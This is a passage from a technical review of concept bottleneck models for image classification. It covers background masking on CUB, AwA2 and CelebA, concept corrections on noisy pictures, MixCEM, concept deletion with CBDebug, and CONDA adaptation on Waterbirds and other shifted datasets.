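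The drop in accuracy can be measured in points or as a share of the original accuracy, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose masking lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and another's from 40% to 20%. The first loses more points, but the second loses a larger share of its accuracy. Neither measure suits every purpose, so it is safest to compare the accuracies before and after masking. On CUB, the regularised model was 3.4 points ahead of the ordinary one before masking and 4.2 points ahead after it.

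Huang and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, and a difference of 0.8 points could easily come from random initialisation. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary bottleneck model on CUB three times, also with a ResNet-18, and its label accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.76 points on clean pictures and 1.16 on noisy ones. The regularised model's advantages on AwA2 (8.5 points) and CelebA (5.0 points) are much larger, so they are better evidence that the penalty had an effect.

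The explanation for the advantage is less certain. Huang and colleagues report that on CUB and AwA2, ranking the models by how concentrated each concept's filters are gives the same order as ranking them by label drop. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and on CelebA the two rankings differ. Huang and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not as proof that better-organised filters cause the robustness.

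They also don't say where their masks came from or what fill they used, and they have no control mask. Their losses on CUB are about three times the 10.5 points that Aniraj and colleagues' ConvNeXt lost there, and retraining the classifier recovered most of those 10.5 points. The older and smaller ResNet-18 may rely more on the background, or the fill may disrupt it more. The mask's outline is especially important on CelebA, because a tight mask around the face would also remove hair and hats, which are evidence for some of the attributes.

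The ranking of models may depend on choices such as what replaces the background. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) describes a test on CUB that replaced the background with randomly coloured noise. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 30.1% and the embedding model's from 80.4% to 40.2%. The embedding model lost less, both in percentage points and as a share of its original accuracy, which is the reverse of Huang's result. The two studies differ in more than the fill, since their ordinary models' accuracies on complete pictures are 13 points apart.

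The noise test also covers Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and harbours, where the ordinary model's score fell from 44.8% to 21.3%. A scene's surroundings are legitimate evidence for its label, so this drop is hard to count as a fault.

### Concept accuracy and the score for always answering "absent"

Masking lowers concept accuracy by only 5 to 6 points on CUB, but that could be enough to make the models less accurate than a program that always answers "absent". If attributes are as rare here as in Koh's version of CUB, that program would be right about 90% of the time, and the models would barely beat it even on complete pictures.

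With 112 concepts, a program that always answers "absent" makes about 11 mistakes per picture. The ordinary model makes about 10 on complete pictures and 16 on masked ones. Six extra mistakes can be enough for the model to confuse similar species, which may explain why a small drop in concept accuracy comes with a large drop in label accuracy.

A model whose concept accuracy is below this baseline can still have useful concept scores. It might rank the pictures well by "white crown" but mark too many crowns as white. The AUC is a better measure because it depends only on the ranking, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use it for this reason. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they also defined the concept labels so that each concept was present in half of the pictures, because labels made in the usual way were so unbalanced that a model could get a high concept accuracy and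 a poor AUC.

Concept AUC can reveal a problem that label accuracy does not. The study included a post-hoc bottleneck model, which adds concepts to a network that has already learned the labels. On CUB, its label accuracy was 69.0%, close to the ordinary bottleneck model's 71.0%, but its average concept AUC was only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary model.

### The correction curves of the same models

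Huang and colleagues also replaced the three models' concepts with true values and, separately, with wrong ones. On CUB, the regularised model gained almost as much accuracy from true values as the ordinary model did, and the embedding model gained less. When every value was wrong, the regularised model lost more than the embedding model. The results on AwA2 and CelebA were similar.

The integrity scores don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that models with higher scores respond more strongly to corrections. The ordinary model scores lower than the regularised one on all three datasets, and lowest of the three models on CelebA, yet it gained the most from corrections. It also started with the lowest label accuracy on every dataset, so it had the most errors to fix. The clearer difference is between the two models that pass on one number per concept and the embedding model, whose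 lists of numbers can still carry other information after a correction.

The ordinary and regularised models respond about equally to corrections, but on AwA2 their masking losses differ by 8.5 points. The penalty acts on the filters of the concept predictor, and a correction discards that predictor's output, so the correction test alone would have shown little benefit from the penalty.

On AwA2, background masking lowered the embedding model's concept accuracy slightly less than the ordinary model's (2.9 points against 3.1), but lowered its label accuracy by 10 points more. The extra loss in label accuracy therefore probably came through something other than the visible concept scores. The embedding model's weak response to concept corrections also suggests this.

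In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the models on CUB with only 10% of the concept labels. The regularised model kept a label accuracy of 63.5%, or 92% of its original accuracy, while the ordinary model fell to 10.4%. They see this as efficient use of scarce annotations. But the regularised model's concept accuracy was 88.3%, probably below the score for always answering "absent", so some of its label accuracy may come from information that the concept names don't cover. Correcting this model's concepts would have helped to test that.

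### Corrections on noisy pictures

Suppose a researcher corrects all the concept values for a photograph of a gull, then does the same for a version whose background or quality has changed. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the label predictor receives the same values both times, so it must give the same label. If the labels differ, something other than the concept values has affected the prediction.

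Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this kind of test with noise. They changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test picture to their minimum or maximum and corrected random groups of concepts. The table gives label accuracy on CUB for the ordinary bottleneck model and for a post-hoc model with a residual channel.

| Model | Pictures | No corrections | 20% of groups | 40% | 60% | 80% | All |
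|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary | noisy | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc, with residual | clean | 71.8% | 76.3% | 80.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| Post-hoc, with residual | noisy | 4.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% | 28.6% | 40.6% | 50.3% |

The ordinary model reaches 98.0% on both clean and noisy pictures because of its design. The post-hoc model is 38 points less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, even when every concept is correct. Without its residual channel, it reaches about 84% on both, so after full correction the channel raises accuracy by about 5 points on clean pictures and lowers it by more than 30 on noisy ones.

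Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Information that bypasses the named concepts helps when pictures resemble the training data but becomes misleading when they don't, and correcting the concepts can't remove it. Concept embedding models have the same weakness. Correcting a concept makes the label predictor use its "present" vector instead of its "absent" vector, but the model computes both from the picture, so noise distorts both.

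Both tests are needed to separate damage to the concept scores, which corrections can repair, from damage that bypasses them. On clean pictures, the residual model's curve rises steadily from 71.8% to 88.1%, which looks like a healthy response to corrections. On noisy pictures without corrections, both models fall below 15%, so both look bad.

Noise affects the bird as well as the sea, so this experiment doesn't isolate the background. Masking the background instead would isolate it, as long as the mask leaves the bird intact. Huang and colleagues had the models and masks to do this but ran the two tests separately.

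The researchers also propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. If it is less accurate, the other information it takes from the picture is lowering its accuracy. They estimate this minimum by training a small network on true concepts, some of them randomly hidden. The minimum is a useful addition to an intervention curve, because a curve can rise at every step and still lie below it.

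### A gate for the extra information

The same paper proposes a model called MixCEM, which is meant to use extra information only when it can be trusted. For each concept, MixCEM learns a "present" vector and an "absent" vector that are the same for every picture. It then adds a residual computed from the picture, scaled by how sure the model is about the concept. For the "present" vector,

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{+} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x),$$

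where $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+}$ is the fixed vector, $r_i^{+}(x)$ the residual and $\hat p_i$ the predicted probability of the concept. $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a gull having a white crown, it keeps 92% of the residual. It keeps 53% at 0.9 and none at 0.5. Noise tends to lower the model's confidence, which shrinks the residual and leaves mostly the fixed vectors, so a correction works almost as it does in an ordinary bottleneck model.

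Training also prepares the label predictor for this by dropping some residuals at random and by including a loss term that penalises wrong labels when the predictor receives only the fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concepts.

The benefits were largest when the concept set was incomplete. On AwA2 with about a tenth of its concepts, MixCEM correctly classified 88.7% of clean pictures and 16.7% of noisy ones before corrections. With all the available concepts corrected, it reached 98.0% and 83.7%. The researchers report that it improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on such noisy pictures. MixCEM also did better than the embedding model when they shrank the pictures to a quarter of their size, and when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. But even after full correction, its accuracy was 14 points lower on noisy pictures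 than on clean ones, so the gate doesn't solve the problem completely.

A changed background is a harder case for such a gate than noise. The TravelingBirds test pictures show places that appeared in training with other species, so the network could be confident in a wrong prediction and keep most of the residual. The results fit this. With the full set of concepts and no corrections, ProbCBM, the ordinary bottleneck model and a hybrid model all did better than MixCEM on the reshuffled backgrounds. With an incomplete set, MixCEM was the most accurate before and after corrections. When every concept was right, it beat IntCEM, an embedding model trained to expect corrections, by more than 10 points.

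In one of the paper's side experiments, MixCEM still improved strongly with corrections after the researchers removed the part of the loss that trains it to predict concepts. The label predictor had learned what the true concepts mean from the loss on the fixed vectors. A steep intervention curve therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise its concepts.

### Deleting the background concepts

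Correcting a concept fixes the model's prediction for one picture at a time. If a model has learned to treat "beach" as evidence for a waterbird, someone would have to correct the concept for every picture where the bird and background don't match. An obvious alternative is to delete the concept from the model.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on two models that find their own concepts, so background concepts appear in the list. The first was PIP-Net, whose concepts are small patches of training pictures, and the second was a post-hoc model whose concepts are phrases scored by CLIP. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. In a second experiment, a language model marked them for the post-hoc model.

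The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, with standard deviations.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, marked by people | Post-hoc, marked by people | Post-hoc, marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 25.8% ± 3.0 |
| delete concepts | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 2.5% ± 1.1 |
| delete and retrain | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 38.0% ± 5.5 |
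| delete, retrain with new weights | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 61.9% ± 15.8 |
| CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 58.3% ± 6.0 |

Deletion alone made the post-hoc model much worse, and a toy model suggests why. The toy model's waterbird score is 3 × (water) + 1 × (webbed feet), and it predicts "landbird" when the score is below 1.5. A gull at sea scores 4. Without the water concept, it scores 1, so the model calls every gull a landbird.

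*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports results that match this pattern. Deleting the weights of background concepts without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 0.397 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 0.232 on land and 0.532 on water. Retraining on the bird concepts alone improved accuracy on the worst combinations of bird and background.

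The fill in background masking causes a similar difficulty. Deleting a concept means setting it to zero for every picture, and a label predictor that never trained on such inputs may fail for that reason alone. The collapse after deleting the background concepts shows that the model depended on them, but not that the bird concepts carry too little information.

Ordinary retraining has the opposite problem, because the training pictures still pair waterbirds with water. After Enouen and Galhotra deleted the marked concepts and retrained the post-hoc model, new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" took their place among the most important ones. Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well:

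1. It records how strongly each deleted concept, such as "beach", responds to each training picture.
2. It copies the data and shuffles the labels in the copy, which breaks the link between labels and backgrounds. A small classifier learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is its estimate that a picture's pair came from the shuffled copy, the picture gets the weight $\eta / (1-\eta)$.
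3. It pastes or blends unwanted background concepts into pictures that have low weights, without changing their labels.
4. It retrains the model on the altered and weighted pictures.

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 95% of all birds have the matching background. A gull over land should then get a weight of 10 and a gull at sea about 0.53, so the rare pictures count as much in total as the common ones.

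CBDebug doubled the post-hoc model's worst-case accuracy, from 25.8% to 51.9%. But the new weights alone did at least as well, and results varied by 16 points between sessions, so we can't tell from the table whether the pasting in step 3 adds anything for this model. For PIP-Net, the full method did better than the weights alone. With this much variation, a single run can prove little in such experiments. Simple deletion, for example, gave the post-hoc model an average accuracy of 61.2% with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

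After CBDebug, the post-hoc model's most important concepts for waterbirds all described birds. Some, such as "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", fit waterbirds, but "orange nape" and "orange eyes" are odd signs of one. For this model, the researchers retrained only the final layer, so CLIP still computed the concept scores from the whole picture, and the score for "orange nape" could still depend on the background. The higher worst-case accuracy shows that the model relies less on the background than before, but masking would be needed to test whether the remaining concept scores depend on the bird.

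### Adapting a model to new backgrounds

Another way to deal with a changed background is to adjust the model after training, using the new pictures without their labels. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, do this for bottleneck models built on CLIP-type networks. They distinguish three ways in which such a model can fail:

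- The concept scores change although the content of the picture hasn't, for example because of noise.
- The scores change correctly, for example from water to land, but the label predictor draws the wrong conclusion.
- The concept set lacks something that the new pictures require.

Their method, CONDA, has one step for each. It adjusts the concept scores to resemble the training scores again, retrains the label predictor, and then adds a few new concepts. Since the new pictures have no labels, two simple classifiers on the same network supply provisional ones. One is CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the original data. CONDA uses the answer from the more confident classifier.

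The table gives accuracy on shifted pictures, averaged over the classes. MetaShift contains everyday photographs sorted by their surroundings, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals.

| Shifted pictures | Concepts | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Bottleneck, unadapted | Bottleneck, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | general concept list | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 60.7% |
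| MetaShift | general concept list | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar damage | learned from the data | 66.7% | 84.1% | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| Camelyon17 | learned from the data | 84.6% | 93.7% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

On Waterbirds, the unadapted model correctly classified 97.8% of the original pictures and 32.0% of the shifted ones. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the model must have relied on the background so heavily that it was wrong more often than right on the shifted pictures.

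Adaptation seems to move a model's accuracy towards that of the classifiers that supply the provisional labels. Choi and colleagues tested 15 combinations of dataset and bottleneck model. Average accuracy rose in the 12 where the unadapted model was worse than the better of the two simple classifiers, and fell in the three where it was better than both. On Waterbirds, the adapted models scored between 60.7% and 62.7%, very close to the zero-shot score.

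How much each of the three steps helped depended on the kind of shift. With noise and similar damage, aligning the concept scores produced most of the improvement. With changed backgrounds, aligning them helped very little, and retraining the label predictor alone worked about as well as the whole method. This suggests that on Waterbirds the concept scores were largely right and the errors came from how the label predictor used them.

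Correcting concepts would not have fixed that fault, because the original concept list for Waterbirds contained no concepts about birds. For a gull photographed in a car park, the correct value of "water" is "absent", and setting it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, "landbird". An accurate correction can therefore make the model worse when the concept describes the background rather than the bird.

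The adapted model's weights also show that a model can become more accurate on new pictures without relying less on the background. After adaptation, land concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues regard this as a successful adjustment to the new data, but the model had partly swapped one link with the scenery for another, and it could fail again if the original backgrounds returned. The concepts that CONDA added are more promising, because three of the five were about birds (feathers, wings and beak), according to the automatic captions the researchers used to name them.
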